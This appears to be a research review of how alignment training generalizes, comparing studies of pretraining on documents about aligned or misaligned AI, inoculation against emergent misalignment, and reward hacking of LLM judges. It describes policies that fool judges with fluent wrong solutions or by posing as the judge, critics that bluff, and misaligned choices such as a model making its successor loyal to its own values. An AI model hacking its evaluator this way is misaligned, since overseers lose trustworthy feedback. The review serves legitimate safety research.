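In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) compared four 6.9-billion-parameter models whose training data differed in its coverage of AI. One was trained on ordinary web text, and another on the same text with most discussion of AI filtered out. The other two were trained on the ordinary text plus synthetic documents, about 1% of the total, in which AI systems faced high-stakes situations. The AI systems chose the aligned action in one model's documents and the misaligned action in the other's. The documents mostly described behaviour, in forms such as research papers, news articles and film plots.

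The test had 4,174 questions, each with a scenario and two possible actions. In one scenario, the model designs its successor and can make it loyal either to the developers' specification or to the model's own values. The researchers wrote documents for 2,671 of the scenarios and none for the rest.

Before any post-training, the model trained on ordinary text chose the misaligned action 45% of the time on scenarios that had matching documents. The rate was 31% with filtered text, 51% with the misaligned documents and 9% with the aligned ones. On scenarios without matching documents, the aligned documents still cut the rate from 40% to 6%, while the misaligned ones left it at 40%. Training on documents about how AI systems behave was enough to change how often the model chose that behaviour, without any feedback. In the crossed experiment above, the essays could therefore create a habit as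 well as a concept, so the researchers would need to measure how often the model shows the behaviour before they give feedback.

Tice and colleagues then gave all four models the same supervised tuning and DPO, and tested them with a system prompt (standing instructions before the conversation) that asked them to be helpful, honest and harmless. The model pretrained on ordinary text chose the misaligned action 34% of the time, and the model pretrained with aligned documents did so 9% of the time. The gap due to pretraining had shrunk from 36 points to 25 but had not disappeared, as the prior explanation predicts.

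The experiment also happened to test how well fairly narrow feedback generalizes. The safety examples in post-training mostly concerned toxic content and dangerous requests, while the evaluation covered deception and the pursuit of power. In the model trained on ordinary text, the feedback generalized only weakly to those subjects. The model trained on aligned documents had almost no room to improve, so we can't tell whether its concepts would have helped the feedback generalize.

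The model that had read about misaligned AI is more informative, because it started post-training with a higher rate of misaligned choices than the model trained on ordinary text and finished with a lower one. If pretrained habits determined the outcome, the order should not have reversed. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour makes that behaviour easier for post-training to target, which is a form of concept reuse. But each model came from a single training run, and the starting difference was only 6 points and appeared only on the scenarios with matching documents. The reversal also depended on timing, since some models remained more misaligned after post-training when the researchers added the documents about misaligned AI later in training.

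For good behaviour, adding aligned documents only in the last 1% of training worked about as well as adding ten times as many throughout. The post-trained model's misalignment rate was 15.2% with the late documents and 13.2% with documents throughout. A group could therefore build the rows of the crossed experiment by continuing to train an existing base model, which avoids most of the cost of pretraining.

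### How far the habit reaches

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026) uses some of the same documents to compare three versions of a model about the size of o4-mini, one of the company's reasoning models. One was trained on 230,000 documents about aligned AI, another on 230,000 about misaligned AI, and the baseline skipped this step. All three then went through supervised tuning and RL on mathematics, code and reasoning, with no safety training.

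On Tice's questions, the models ranked in the expected order, but the differences were smaller. On chat tests, including deception in realistic conversations and compliance with OpenAI's specification, the two kinds of documents gave similar results in all but two cases. On tests of agents, including secret rule-breaking and cheating on impossible coding problems, the three models' averages did not differ significantly. The habit the documents created apparently depended on the situation being similar to those in the documents.

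Neither set of documents left the model worse than the baseline on any chat test. On a benchmark of concern for human well-being, the model trained on documents about misaligned AI behaved better than the one trained on documents about aligned AI. OpenAI tentatively suggests that both sets make alignment failures more salient and so help RL instil good conduct more efficiently. If so, this would favour concepts over habits, because the two sets encourage opposite habits but concern the same distinction between aligned and misaligned AI.

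However, the baseline model received no other text in place of the documents, so part of the shared gain might have come from extra text of any kind. The RL also gave no feedback on conduct. The experiment therefore tests how far a habit generalizes and provides at most weak evidence about concept reuse.

The most direct comparison between describing a value and displaying it is in *Alignment midtraining for animals* (Brazilek and Tidmarsh, 2026). Brazilek and Tidmarsh trained Llama 3.1 8B either on documents that linked AI assistants and successful institutions with concern for animal welfare, or on question-and-answer pairs in which an assistant showed that concern. On 26 new questions about animals, the model trained on documents scored 77% and the model trained on pairs scored 40%. But the first model learned from 5.12 million relevant tokens and the second from 0.19 million, so the form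 of the text may not be the reason for the gap. The advantage disappeared after ordinary post-training on 5,000 unrelated examples.

### Equal habits with different results

A better test would start from models with the same habits but different pretraining. *Pretraining Curricula Enable Selective Fine-tuning* (Bruijns, Rubruck and colleagues, 2026) came close to this with small transformers trained on invented biographies. A sentence counted as misaligned if it broke one of the biographies' rules, such as that anyone named Bob works as a builder. The share of misaligned sentences rose from 5% to 80% during pretraining in one curriculum and stayed at 40% in the other, so that both groups of models saw the same amount of misaligned text. The researchers then fine-tuned all the models on rule-following sentences only.

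After fine-tuning, both groups almost never broke a rule when they wrote freely. The researchers also gave the models prompts that triggered a particular rule and measured the probability of breaking it. This probability had been about the same for the two groups before fine-tuning, but afterwards it was clearly lower for the models from the rising curriculum, even though they had the worse habit at the end of pretraining, when they broke more rules in free writing. With 20 seeds for each curriculum, this is better evidence than the single reversal in Tice's experiment.

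How the models represented the rules seems to explain the result. Models trained on the rising curriculum relied more on a single step in the first layer, in which the last word of the prompt attends to the word that triggers the rule. Blocking that step caused more rule-breaking in these models than in the others. Fine-tuning may more easily strengthen a rule that the network handles in one place.

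A second experiment by Bruijns and colleagues shows that a broad effect is not always evidence of a useful concept. The researchers taught small models two tasks, copying the first symbol of a string and copying the last, then trained them to refuse one. The refusal spread to the other task in models that had learned both together, but much less in models that had first learned mainly one. In the models that learned both together, the two tasks depended on the same attention layer. In the other group, disabling that layer cut accuracy on copying the first symbol to 2% but left accuracy on copying the last at 99%.

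Feedback can spread widely either because the model has a general concept or because it can't keep two behaviours apart. A study of how widely feedback spreads should therefore include a behaviour that ought to stay the same. In the false-assumptions example, the model should not start objecting to questions without false assumptions. Bruijns and colleagues' comparison has a weakness, because it included all 100 models in one group but only 22 of the 100 trained on both tasks together. The other 78 did not learn the tasks well enough.

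### A concept confined to one context

A larger experiment deliberately gave a model descriptions of bad behaviour while keeping the behaviour rare in ordinary use. In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026) studied emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on a narrow kind of bad behaviour starts to misbehave in unrelated situations. They added a new token to the vocabulary of a 120-billion-parameter base model to name a quarantine mode. In mid-training, the model read 300 million tokens of documents about AI systems that behave unsafely in this mode and normally outside it.

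The researchers then fine-tuned the model on dangerous financial, medical and sports advice, with a system prompt that placed it in quarantine mode. Without the token, the model gave dangerous advice on 21% of new questions and misbehaved in 17% of broader tests. The rates were 49% and 41% for a model fine-tuned with the same prompts but without the mid-training. Harmless features of the same training examples, such as answering in German or in Shakespearean prose, still carried over to some degree without the token, so the documents had changed which parts of the fine-tuning spread.

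The model's initial rate of misbehavior explains little of this. Before the fine-tuning on dangerous advice, the mid-trained model misbehaved on 0% of advice questions and 2% of broader tests, both with the ordinary prompt and with prompts that mentioned a quarantine, sandbox or simulation mode in plain English. Afterwards it gave dangerous advice 21% of the time with the ordinary prompt and 51% with the word "quarantine". But there can be large differences in log-odds between rates that all measure near zero, and the prompts that mentioned a mode also resembled the ones used in fine-tuning.

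O'Brien and colleagues included the control that OpenAI's experiment lacked. They gave some models documents about a quarantine mode with harmless effects, such as turning every conversation to baking. These documents reduced broad misbehaviour by 13 points on average, compared with 20 for documents about unsafe behaviour, so about two thirds of the broad effect did not require any description of misconduct. The content mattered more for dangerous advice, which fell by 9 points with the harmless documents and 32 with the documents about unsafe behaviour.

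They also replaced fine-tuning with RL that rewarded dangerous advice. Without any safeguard, misbehaviour rose almost to the maximum, both on new advice questions and in broader tests. Documents covering three kinds of unsafe behaviour confined it to the quarantine mode in every run. When the documents covered only one kind, misbehaviour appeared outside that mode in at least one run.

Every run lasted for a fixed number of RL steps, but the step at which a model began to learn the dangerous advice varied widely between seeds. A model that has barely started learning by the final step will look well contained because it has little misbehaviour to spread. O'Brien and colleagues therefore advise readers to look at individual runs and to compare each model's behaviour inside and outside the quarantine mode.

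The same problem would affect the crossed experiment on displays and descriptions. A model that has read descriptions may learn faster from narrow feedback than the control, and a comparison at step 500 would then confuse faster learning with broader generalization. The group should instead compare models once they reach the same rate on the trained subject, and report learning speed separately because the prior explanation also makes predictions about it.

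The method's success depended heavily on the set-up. It did not work consistently for a 30-billion-parameter model from the same family and had mixed effects at 550 billion. When the researchers repeated the main 120-billion-parameter recipe on a new sample of documents, the misbehaviour rates were 26% and 19% instead of 21% and 17%. Those differences give a rough idea of how much results can vary between mid-training runs, which studies with a single run per condition can't estimate.

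### When frequency matters

Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, varied frequency directly and measured how far the effects of later fine-tuning spread. They built a synthetic world with ten domains, which correspond to topics, and twelve tasks. Each task has two valid answers, one for each variant of the task. For instance, the correct answer might be the last step of a sequence under the first variant and the first step under the second. They arbitrarily called the first variant aligned and the second misaligned.

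Researchers pretrained small GPT-2 models on data with different shares of misaligned answers, then tuned them to give aligned answers everywhere. They then fine-tuned each model on misaligned answers for one task in one domain and measured how often it gave misaligned answers on that task in other domains.

On the easiest task, the pretraining mix hardly mattered. Misalignment in other domains rose by 15% to 18% whether misaligned answers made up 32.5% of the pretraining data or all of it. On the hardest task, the rise in other domains grew from about 7% to about 15% as that share went from 32.5% to 100%. It also grew from 20% to 37% of the effect in the fine-tuned domain, so a stronger effect there does not account for the growth. These figures imply that the effect in the fine-tuned domain rose only from about 35% to 40%.

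Here either cause seems to be enough for a spread of about 15%, whether the behaviour is very common in pretraining or the model has learned the task well. Askin and colleagues found in another synthetic world that misalignment spread further on tasks the models had learned better, though they compared only six tasks. They suggest that a well-learned task uses the same computations in every domain, so a change in one domain carries over to the others, which is close to what concept reuse requires. If so, frequency matters mainly where the model lacks these shared computations, and a group that tested only the easy task would wrongly conclude that frequency never matters.

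The two tasks differ in more than difficulty, and the answers have no meaning beyond the rules that generate them. The experiment can show how habits and shared computations combine, but not whether large language models have a shared computation for helpfulness.

In a companion experiment with real language models, Askin and colleagues crossed three topics (medicine, finance and sport) with four tasks (advice, tutoring, critique and summarization) and fine-tuned models on bad answers for one combination of topic and task. The misbehaviour spread readily to other topics but less readily to other tasks. A test that changes only the topic, such as from cooking to law, would therefore overstate how broadly the effects of feedback spread. The crossed experiment should also change the task, for example by asking the model to summarize a document that rests on a false assumption.

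Good examples from almost any single combination of topic and task brought the same models' misbehaviour down to nearly zero everywhere. Both explanations predict this recovery, because the models had usually behaved well in all these situations before the researchers misaligned them. The narrow feedback may have selected a broad concept, or the models may have returned to an old habit.

### Representations before and after feedback

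Another approach is to look for the concepts inside the model. Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, asked whether a base model's internal activations predict how feedback will spread. They used DPO to train four base models on one value at a time, such as a particular kind of honesty, with 4,000 preference pairs for each of 49 values. They then measured the effect on 66 values in scenarios where two values conflict. If a model's actions agree with some value at rate *a* before training and at a higher rate *a*′ afterwards, the effect is

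$$G = \frac{a' - a}{1 - a}$$

so a score of 0.5 means that training closed half the remaining gap. If the rate falls, they divide the change by *a* instead.

The researchers represented each value by comparing the base model's activations on responses that support it with its activations on responses that oppose it. The more similar two values were by the best activation measures, the more training on one tended to affect the other, with a rank correlation of 0.45. Similarity between written descriptions of the values barely predicted this effect, with a correlation of 0.05. When the researchers repeated the experiment with supervised tuning instead of DPO, the activation measures again predicted these effects best.

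These representations existed before the feedback, so feedback cannot have created them. Among the studies of representations, this result is therefore the best support for concept reuse, but it is only a moderate correlation. Two values may have similar representations because the same kinds of text display both, and shared habits could then explain the spread. Liu and colleagues also found that a separate text model predicted the spread much better when it compared example responses instead of descriptions, so similarity in the behaviour itself explains some of the prediction. A useful next step would be to add each value's starting rate in the base model as a competing predictor and see how much of the correlation remains.

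A model can also use one representation for opposite kinds of conduct. In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) gave Gemma 3 27B pairs of tasks and recorded which it chose in its default role as an assistant. They then trained a probe, a linear formula applied to the model's activations, to predict these preferences. When prompted to play an evil character, the model had preferences that correlated negatively with the assistant's, at −0.15. The probe was trained only on the assistant's preferences but still predicted the evil character's, with a correlation of 0.24. It usually scored harmful tasks below harmless ones, but it scored them higher when the model played the evil character.

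The researchers could also change the model's choices by adding the probe's direction to the activations for one task and subtracting it from the activations for the other. Across six characters, this moved the chance of choosing the first task from about 5% to about 95%. The characters therefore share this representation, and it can control their choices. But it seems to track whatever the current character prefers rather than good conduct, so feedback would still have to select the character.

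The result also doesn't show that feedback training relied on this representation. Gilg and colleagues studied models after post-training, which may have created the representation or extended it to new characters. Even if the representation existed earlier, training could have produced good behaviour by changing other parts of the network, for example by building a separate habit for each kind of request. Adding a direction to a finished model's activations shows what that direction can do in that model, not what changed during training.

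To test whether feedback relies on a pretrained concept, researchers could find the direction that represents the concept in a base model, block it while training on narrow feedback, and restore it afterwards. As a control, they would block a random direction of the same size. If feedback works through the shared concept, blocking it should reduce improvement on other subjects much more than on the trained one. If feedback builds separate habits, blocking the concept should make no more difference than blocking the random direction. A null result would be hard to interpret, because the network might also represent the concept in another direction. A large drop in improvement on other subjects, with normal learning on the trained one, would be hard to explain by habits alone.

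## Evaluator strength against the strength of the trained model

According to the evaluator-advantage explanation, RLHF worked because evaluators could still judge the outputs well. That success may have depended on the evaluator's own accuracy, whichever model it judged, or on its lead over that model. Wang (2026) calls these the judge account and the gap account in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*. If the judge account is right, developers can keep an evaluator that has worked and train stronger models against it. If the gap account is right, an unchanged evaluator becomes less safe as the models improve, so developers have to improve it as fast as the models.

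### Telling accuracy from lead

Let *J* be the strength of the judge, *P* the strength of the policy, and *Y* an outcome such as the number of training steps before the policy starts to hack the judge. The simplest model is

$$Y = a + b_J J + b_P P$$

If the outcome depends only on the judge's lead over the trained model, then *Y* = *a* + *c*(*J* − *P*), so *b_J* is *c* and *b_P* is −*c*. If only the judge's strength matters, *b_P* is zero. A better judge delays hacking under both accounts, so an experiment that changes only the judge can't distinguish them.

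Adding the gap to the model as a third variable doesn't help, because *J* and *P* already determine it. The experiment has to vary the policy as well as the judge, as in this invented example:

| Judge strength | Policy strength | Gap | Steps before hacking, if the gap decides | Steps before hacking, if the judge decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 2 | 40 | 30 |
| 3 | 2 | 1 | 20 | 30 |
| 4 | 1 | 3 | 60 | 40 |
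| 4 | 2 | 2 | 40 | 40 |

The top and bottom rows have equal gaps but different judges. The gap account predicts the same result in both, while the judge account predicts that the better judge stays reliable for longer. This comparison doesn't depend on the straight-line model, because any function of *J* − *P* has the same value in both rows.

The truth may also lie between the judge account and the gap account. Suppose *b_P* = −λ*b_J*, where λ is 0 under the judge account and 1 under the gap account. Raising both strengths by one unit then changes the outcome by *b_J*(1 − λ). If two cells with equal gaps give different results, λ isn't 1, but it could still be 0.5.

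The account that predicts a zero coefficient for the policy is easier to test than the one that predicts equal and opposite coefficients for the judge and the policy. A zero coefficient stays zero whatever units researchers use, but they can compare the sizes of two coefficients only if they measure judges and policies on the same scale. There is no obvious common scale for how well one model solves problems and how well another recognizes solutions.

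### Twelve pairings of judge and policy

Wang trained two policies on GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems, with a language model as the judge. Wang gave the judge a problem and a proposed solution, but not the correct answer, and asked whether the final answer was right. The reward rose with the probability the judge assigned to "Yes" relative to "No". The policies were Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, which solved 33% and 61% of 200 held-out problems after supervised tuning. Training used GRPO without a KL penalty for 150 to 250 steps, with two to four seeds in each cell.

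Three Qwen2.5 judges, with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters, and a Llama judge with 3 billion were each paired with both policies. Three other judges were paired with only the smaller policy and one with only the larger, making 12 cells.

Before training, Wang set each judge's acceptance threshold so that it accepted 80% of the policy's correct answers. If the judge accepted a share *F*₀ of wrong answers at the start and accepts a share *F* later, the fooled fraction is

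$$h = \frac{F - F_0}{1 - F_0}$$

It is 0 when the judge is as reliable as it was at the start and 1 when it accepts every wrong answer. The onset of hacking is the first step at which *h* reaches a threshold, originally 0.5, and stays there for two consecutive five-step windows. The plateau is the average of *h* over steps 101 to 150. Wang measured the judge's accuracy by its AUC, the chance that it scores a random correct answer above a random wrong one, so 0.5 is guessing. The eight fully crossed cells gave these results, with the smaller policy first in each entry:

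| Judge | AUC at the start | Steps to *h* = 0.3 | Steps to *h* = 0.5 | Plateau |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5B | 0.740 / 0.677 | 14 / 17 | 19 / 21 | 0.98 / 0.97 |
| Llama 3B | 0.762 / 0.697 | 19 / 34 | 39 / 46 | 0.83 / 0.80 |
| Qwen 3B | 0.844 / 0.808 | 17 / 23 | 26 / 37 | 0.82 / 0.65 |
| Qwen 7B | 0.885 / 0.873 | 49 / 45 | 192 / 90 | 0.37 / 0.41 |

The policies learned to write fluent wrong solutions. The 7-billion-parameter judge accepted one in which every step was right except the last, which added 5, 8 and 28 to get 31. Wang and an AI agent examined 220 such answers and found that 127 first went wrong in the plan for solving the problem and 54 in the arithmetic.

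Before running the 3-billion-parameter Qwen judge, Wang picked two pairs of cells in which the cell with the weaker judge had the larger gap. In both pairs, hacking started sooner in that cell, although the gap account predicts that it should start no sooner where the gap is larger. In the first pair, the smaller policy with the 3-billion-parameter judge had a gap of 2.40 and started hacking after 26 steps, while the larger policy with the 7-billion-parameter judge had a gap of 1.49 and started after 90. In the second pair, hacking started after 19 steps with the larger gap and 37 with the smaller one.

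The 3.5-fold difference is probably an overestimate. The threshold of 0.5 is just above the plateau for the 7-billion-parameter judge, so one of the four runs in the slower cell never reached it. With a threshold of 0.3, the difference is 2.6-fold. Wang prefers this threshold but adopted it for these pairs only after seeing most of the data. The difference also persists when measured by KL divergence instead of steps, so it isn't just an effect of one policy moving faster. The smaller policy reached 0.3 at 5 to 7 nats of KL divergence and the larger one at 13.5 to 16, although only two of the four runs with the larger policy recorded the divergence.

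This counts against a strict gap account, provided that the gap was larger in the cells that failed sooner. Wang defined the gap as the log-odds of the judge's AUC minus the log-odds of the policy's accuracy. Equal log-odds do not mean equal strength, because a judge with an AUC of 0.5 is useless, while a policy that solves half the problems is fairly good. In the pair with the 3.5-fold difference, the policies differ by 1.16 on this scale and the judges by only 0.24, and a different scale could change which cell has the larger gap. The ratio of the judge's parameters to the policy's is a much cruder measure, but it gives the same order as Wang's gap in both pairs.

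### Why twelve cells are too few

Across all 12 cells, the judge's AUC had a rank correlation of −0.69 with the plateau (95% interval −0.94 to −0.14), so policies fooled the more accurate judges less deeply. The gap's correlation with the plateau was only −0.30, and its interval includes zero. This comparison favors the judge account only weakly, because the interval for the difference between the two correlations runs from −0.95 to 0.00. For the onset of hacking, neither correlation is distinguishable from zero.

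The evidence is so weak because the design's twelve cells contain only two policies. Wang's gap is the log-odds of the AUC minus a constant for each policy, so the gap and the AUC rank the judges identically among cells that share a policy. The two accounts therefore differ only in how they compare one policy with the other. Adding a third and a fourth policy would help more than adding seeds or judges, which would measure the difference between the current two more precisely without showing whether it comes from their strength or from some other peculiarity of the two models.

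A judge's measured accuracy depends partly on the strength of the policy it judges. All four shared judges were less accurate on the larger policy's answers than on the smaller one's, presumably because a better solver's mistakes are harder to spot. If raters become less accurate because a new model is stronger, that drop could count as evidence for either account. To separate the two causes, researchers could measure every judge's accuracy on the same set of answers from a model outside the experiment, and separately report each judge's accuracy on each policy's answers.

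The effect of policy size depends on the threshold. In Wang's preregistered analysis, the larger policy fooled the 7-billion-parameter judge in about half the time, and policy size had no clear effect with the weaker Qwen judges. At the lower threshold of 0.3, the difference under the strongest judge almost disappeared, and under the 3-billion-parameter judge the larger policy took 1.3 times as long as the smaller one, the opposite of what the gap account predicts. Wang did not adopt the registered conclusion. On a log-scale average over the four shared judges in the table, the larger policy took about 27% longer to reach 0.3 and about 4% less time to reach 0.5. Neither number looks like a coefficient equal in size and opposite in sign to the judge's.

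Errors in the gold labels also matter when differences are this small. Wang used a program to extract each final answer, and it sometimes took a later number in the text instead. In a check of 50 accepted answers from the larger policy under the 7-billion-parameter judge, 12 that had been labeled wrong were correct. Correcting the labels lowers that cell's plateau from 0.41 to 0.37, the same as the smaller policy's.

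Wang also tried to predict hacking from measurements taken before training. The best of eight candidate measures had a rank correlation of 0.95 with the plateau in the first eight cells, compared with 0.76 for AUC. But when Wang fixed the formula and tested it on three new judges, its average error was 0.19, twice that of AUC. Three judges are too few to settle which measure is better, because a random measure would put them in the right order one time in six.

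### Hacking without any success to lose

Wang's policies showed little of the early improvement that precedes the decline in the usual picture of overoptimization. Average accuracy on held-out problems never rose by more than 3.7 points, about one standard error, in any cell. Under the weakest judges, accuracy collapsed, in one case from 33% to 2%.

Wang repeated the training with a reward for answers that matched the key, to check whether the recipe was too short to teach anything. On 500 held-out problems, the larger policy gained 5.4 points, with an interval from 1.3 to 9.6, so the judge's errors seem to have prevented this policy from learning under the judge. The smaller policy gained 2.2 points, which is within the noise, so its lack of improvement under the judges may be due to the recipe.

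Accuracy during training would have made the improvement look larger. After 50 steps with the 3-billion-parameter judge, the larger policy's sampled answers were right 23 points more often, but its most likely answer to each problem was right only 3.5 points more often, a difference within the noise. Training had mostly made the policy give its most likely answer more consistently. Runs with the answer key showed the same early rise, so the rise was not a sign of hacking.

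Wang's experiment measures how quickly a policy finds errors in a judge whose feedback improves it little or not at all. InstructGPT's evaluators did improve the model, and Wang's experiment doesn't show how long such useful feedback stays useful as the policy grows stronger.

### A judge that the policy overtakes

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, studied a case in which the feedback was useful at first. At Google DeepMind, they trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition-style mathematics, using a frozen copy of the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as the judge. The judge could solve about 67% of the validation problems itself. The trained model started slightly below that level and soon passed it.

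The policy's accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then fell while its reward kept rising. It learned to add comments in which it posed as the judge, which appeared in about 90% of cases by 30% of the way through training. The judge's own assessments shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

Kenton and colleagues write that reward hacking worsens when the judge is weaker than the policy, which is a version of the gap account. Their experiment is consistent with this account but doesn't separate it from the judge account. When they weakened the judge further by switching off its chain of thought and limiting its answer to fewer than fifty words, hacking came faster, as both accounts predict. The judge also became less reliable as the policy overtook it, but by then the policy had received more training against the judge's errors, so the weak-optimization explanation also fits.

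A cleaner test would use the same judge to train two policies, one straight from supervised tuning and one with extra training against an answer key. If a policy's lead over the judge matters, the stronger policy should hack the judge at a smaller KL divergence from its own starting point.

Their main result is for debate training, a way of strengthening the evaluator. The policy also plays a critic that argues against each solution before the judge decides, and the critic receives whatever share of the reward the solver loses. Accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed near that level over many further steps, compared with a peak of 77.3% for training with an answer key. Debate closed about 45% of the accuracy gap between training with the ordinary judge and training with the key.

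Debate is interesting for the two accounts because the judge gets help from a model as strong as the policy. If the critic adds *kP* to the judge's effective strength, the lead becomes

$$(J + kP) - P = J - (1-k)P$$

If *k* is 1, the policy's growing strength no longer reduces the lead. If *k* is negative, the critic makes the evaluator worse, which can happen. Before the researchers limited critique length, the critic won almost every debate by exploiting the judge's preference for long arguments. With the weakened judge, the critic bluffed and invented quotations. Crossing debate with several policy sizes would show whether *k* is positive and whether it stays the same as policies grow.

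Kenton and colleagues found an interaction between debate and judge strength. A rebuttal by the solver gave no advantage in preliminary runs with the standard judge, but it raised the weakened judge's accuracy nearly to the level the standard judge reached without a rebuttal.

Debate may have been more stable partly because it trained the solver more slowly. The debate runs used a quarter of the baseline's learning rate, and only about half of each batch trained the solver. A policy that changes more slowly takes longer to exploit the judge's errors. Debate's higher peak is harder to explain by slower training, but it was only 2 points higher. Comparing debate with the baseline at equal KL divergence would help separate the effect of better evaluation from that of weaker optimization.

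### Varying the evaluator and the policy in other settings

Gao and colleagues varied evaluator strength with learned reward models instead of prompted judges. They trained a policy with 1.2 billion parameters against proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. In the formula from the section on penalty strength, *R*(*d*) = *d*(*a* − *b* log *d*), the constant *a* stayed the same for all sizes and *b* fell smoothly as the reward model grew. The gold score therefore peaked later and higher with larger reward models. They also found weak evidence that reward models with the same loss on held-out comparisons were equally robust, whatever their size and amount of training data, which suggests that size matters mainly because larger reward models are more accurate.

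Hou, Du and colleagues (2024) found that larger reward models produced only modest gains in policy training, so the effect of reward model size may be small in other training recipes.

The policies of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters that peaked at almost the same divergence were trained against a reward model of only 12 million parameters. Gao and colleagues repeated the comparison with a reward model of 3 billion and saw similar results, which completes a two-by-two design. If the gap account were right, the larger policy should have overoptimized sooner with both reward models, and it did not. This favours the judge account, even when the reward model is 500 times smaller than the larger policy. But a reward model trained on 90,000 labelled comparisons doesn't have to be able to write good answers, so parameter counts may greatly exaggerate how much stronger the policy is. Gao and colleagues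 also thought that their policies were not capable enough to manipulate a reward model deliberately, and warned that their trends might break down once policies can.

A study of open-ended questions provides similar evidence. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained models on medical and scientific questions. Each question had a rubric, a weighted list of things a good answer should contain, and a verifier model checked the answer against each item. The weak verifier, GPT-4o-mini, agreed with a panel of three frontier models on 83% of medical items and 76% of scientific ones. The strong verifier, GPT-OSS-120B, agreed on 92% of both.

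At each checkpoint, the researchers calculated the weighted share of items newly credited by the verifier since the previous checkpoint that all three panel members rejected. With the weak verifier and a 7-billion-parameter policy, this share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the strong verifier, it stayed between 15% and 28%, with no upward trend. A rising share doesn't necessarily mean more cheating, because a policy that already satisfies the easy items has fewer genuine gains left to make. But an outside medical benchmark supports the researchers' interpretation. By the end of training, the policy trained with the weak verifier had lost a quarter of its improvement on that benchmark, while the one trained with the strong verifier had kept nearly all of its improvement.

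The researchers then kept the weak verifier and tried policies of 14 and 32 billion parameters. All three policies started near 39% and rose by about 25 points, so policy strength had no visible effect on the rate of hacking. However, the researchers tested the strong verifier only with the smallest policy, which has 7 billion parameters. A strong verifier might be safe for that policy and fail for a larger one, and these runs would not show it. Each configuration also had a single training run.

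Mahmoud and colleagues also found that, after medical training with the strong verifier, the panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubric. Without the rubric, the same panel preferred the original model on 78.4%. The trained model's answers were more complete but less accurate and much less concise. About 90% of the rubric's weight rewarded answers for including something, and little of it penalized errors or padding. A strong verifier could therefore apply its instructions well and still reward worse answers, because the instructions were incomplete. If the gold measure had been the panel's score on the same rubric, it would not have detected this failure.

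### When the best evaluator depends on the policy

The discussion so far, like both accounts, assumes that each evaluator has a single strength and that more strength is better. For a fixed policy, the more accurate evaluator also has the larger lead over it, so both accounts predict that every policy should do best with the same evaluator.

Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, trained several language models from the Pythia and Llama 3.2 families against four public reward models and used a fifth as the gold standard. The reward model that produced the largest gain in gold reward differed from one language model to another.

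Their explanation is based on reward variance. For a given prompt, take two responses *y* and *y*′ that the policy writes independently. The reward variance is half the average squared difference between their scores:

$$\mathrm{Var}[r] = \tfrac{1}{2}\, \mathbb{E}\big[(r(y) - r(y'))^2\big]$$

Accuracy depends only on whether the reward model ranks responses correctly, while variance depends on how far apart it scores the responses that the policy tends to write. If those scores are nearly equal, the policy has little to learn from. Razin and colleagues proved that the time needed to raise the average reward by a fixed amount grows at least in proportion to Var^(−1/3), where Var is the variance averaged over the training prompts. Cutting the variance to a thousandth would therefore multiply this lower bound by ten.

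An evaluator's usefulness depends on the policy's prior. Suppose a question has two equally good answers, A and B, and one reward model scores only A highly while another scores only B highly. A policy that sometimes writes A and almost never B will learn quickly from the first reward model and hardly at all from the second. For a policy with the opposite habits, the order reverses. The proof uses essentially this construction.

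In another experiment, the researchers built a perfectly accurate reward model with low variance by moving the gold scores closer together without changing their order. A 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model learned more slowly from it than from reward models that ranked only 59% to 66% of the policy's own response pairs correctly. Across the reward models, the increase in gold reward after one pass through the data had a correlation of 0.83 with variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own responses. The second correlation is negative partly because the artificial model was included. Longer training with the inaccurate reward models eventually helped less and sometimes did harm.

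In experiments on reward hacking, a policy will learn little from a judge whose scores are nearly constant, so the judge will look hard to hack after a fixed number of steps. A researcher could mistake this weak optimization for a strong evaluator. The manipulation checks for each cell should therefore include the reward variance at the start of training.

Razin and colleagues mainly measured the speed of improvement, so their result doesn't refute the judge account of hacking. It does show that a regression with one number for the judge and one for the policy can leave out an important interaction. A group with enough runs should compare the full ranking of judges under each policy before fitting *b_J* and *b_P*.

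### Judges weaker than the policy

The available evidence mostly favours the judge account, but little of it comes from the case that worries people, in which the judge is weaker than the policy. In 11 of Wang's 12 cells, the judge was at least as large as the policy. The exception paired the larger policy with a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 judge. That judge was hardly weaker at the task, solving 58.5% of the problems compared with the policy's 61%. Hacking was no faster with it than with the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen judge. But the plateau with the 1.5-billion-parameter judge was already 0.97, which left almost no room for deeper hacking, and the two judges came from different families.

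Wang also describes an unpublished manuscript in which Raychev, Lile and Rafailov crossed policies and reward models of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters on creative writing. They found that reward-model size mattered more than policy size. But creative writing has no answer key, so it is hard to tell when a policy has become stronger than its reward model.

The lead might start to matter only once the judge has lost it:

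$$Y = a + b_J J - c\,\max(0,\, P - J)$$

The last term is zero until the policy becomes stronger than the judge. Experiments in which the judge stays stronger would therefore support the judge account but could not measure *c*, however many cells they had. Such a threshold is plausible, because Wang cites earlier work on other kinds of RL agents in which exploitation of a faulty reward rose abruptly with capability.

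Finding it would take several policies and several judges that are worse at the task than some of those policies. The smallest useful version has four cells, with these invented strengths:

| | Judge leads by 1 | Judge trails by 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Judge of strength 3 | Policy of strength 2 | Policy of strength 4 |
| Judge of strength 4 | Policy of strength 3 | Policy of strength 5 |

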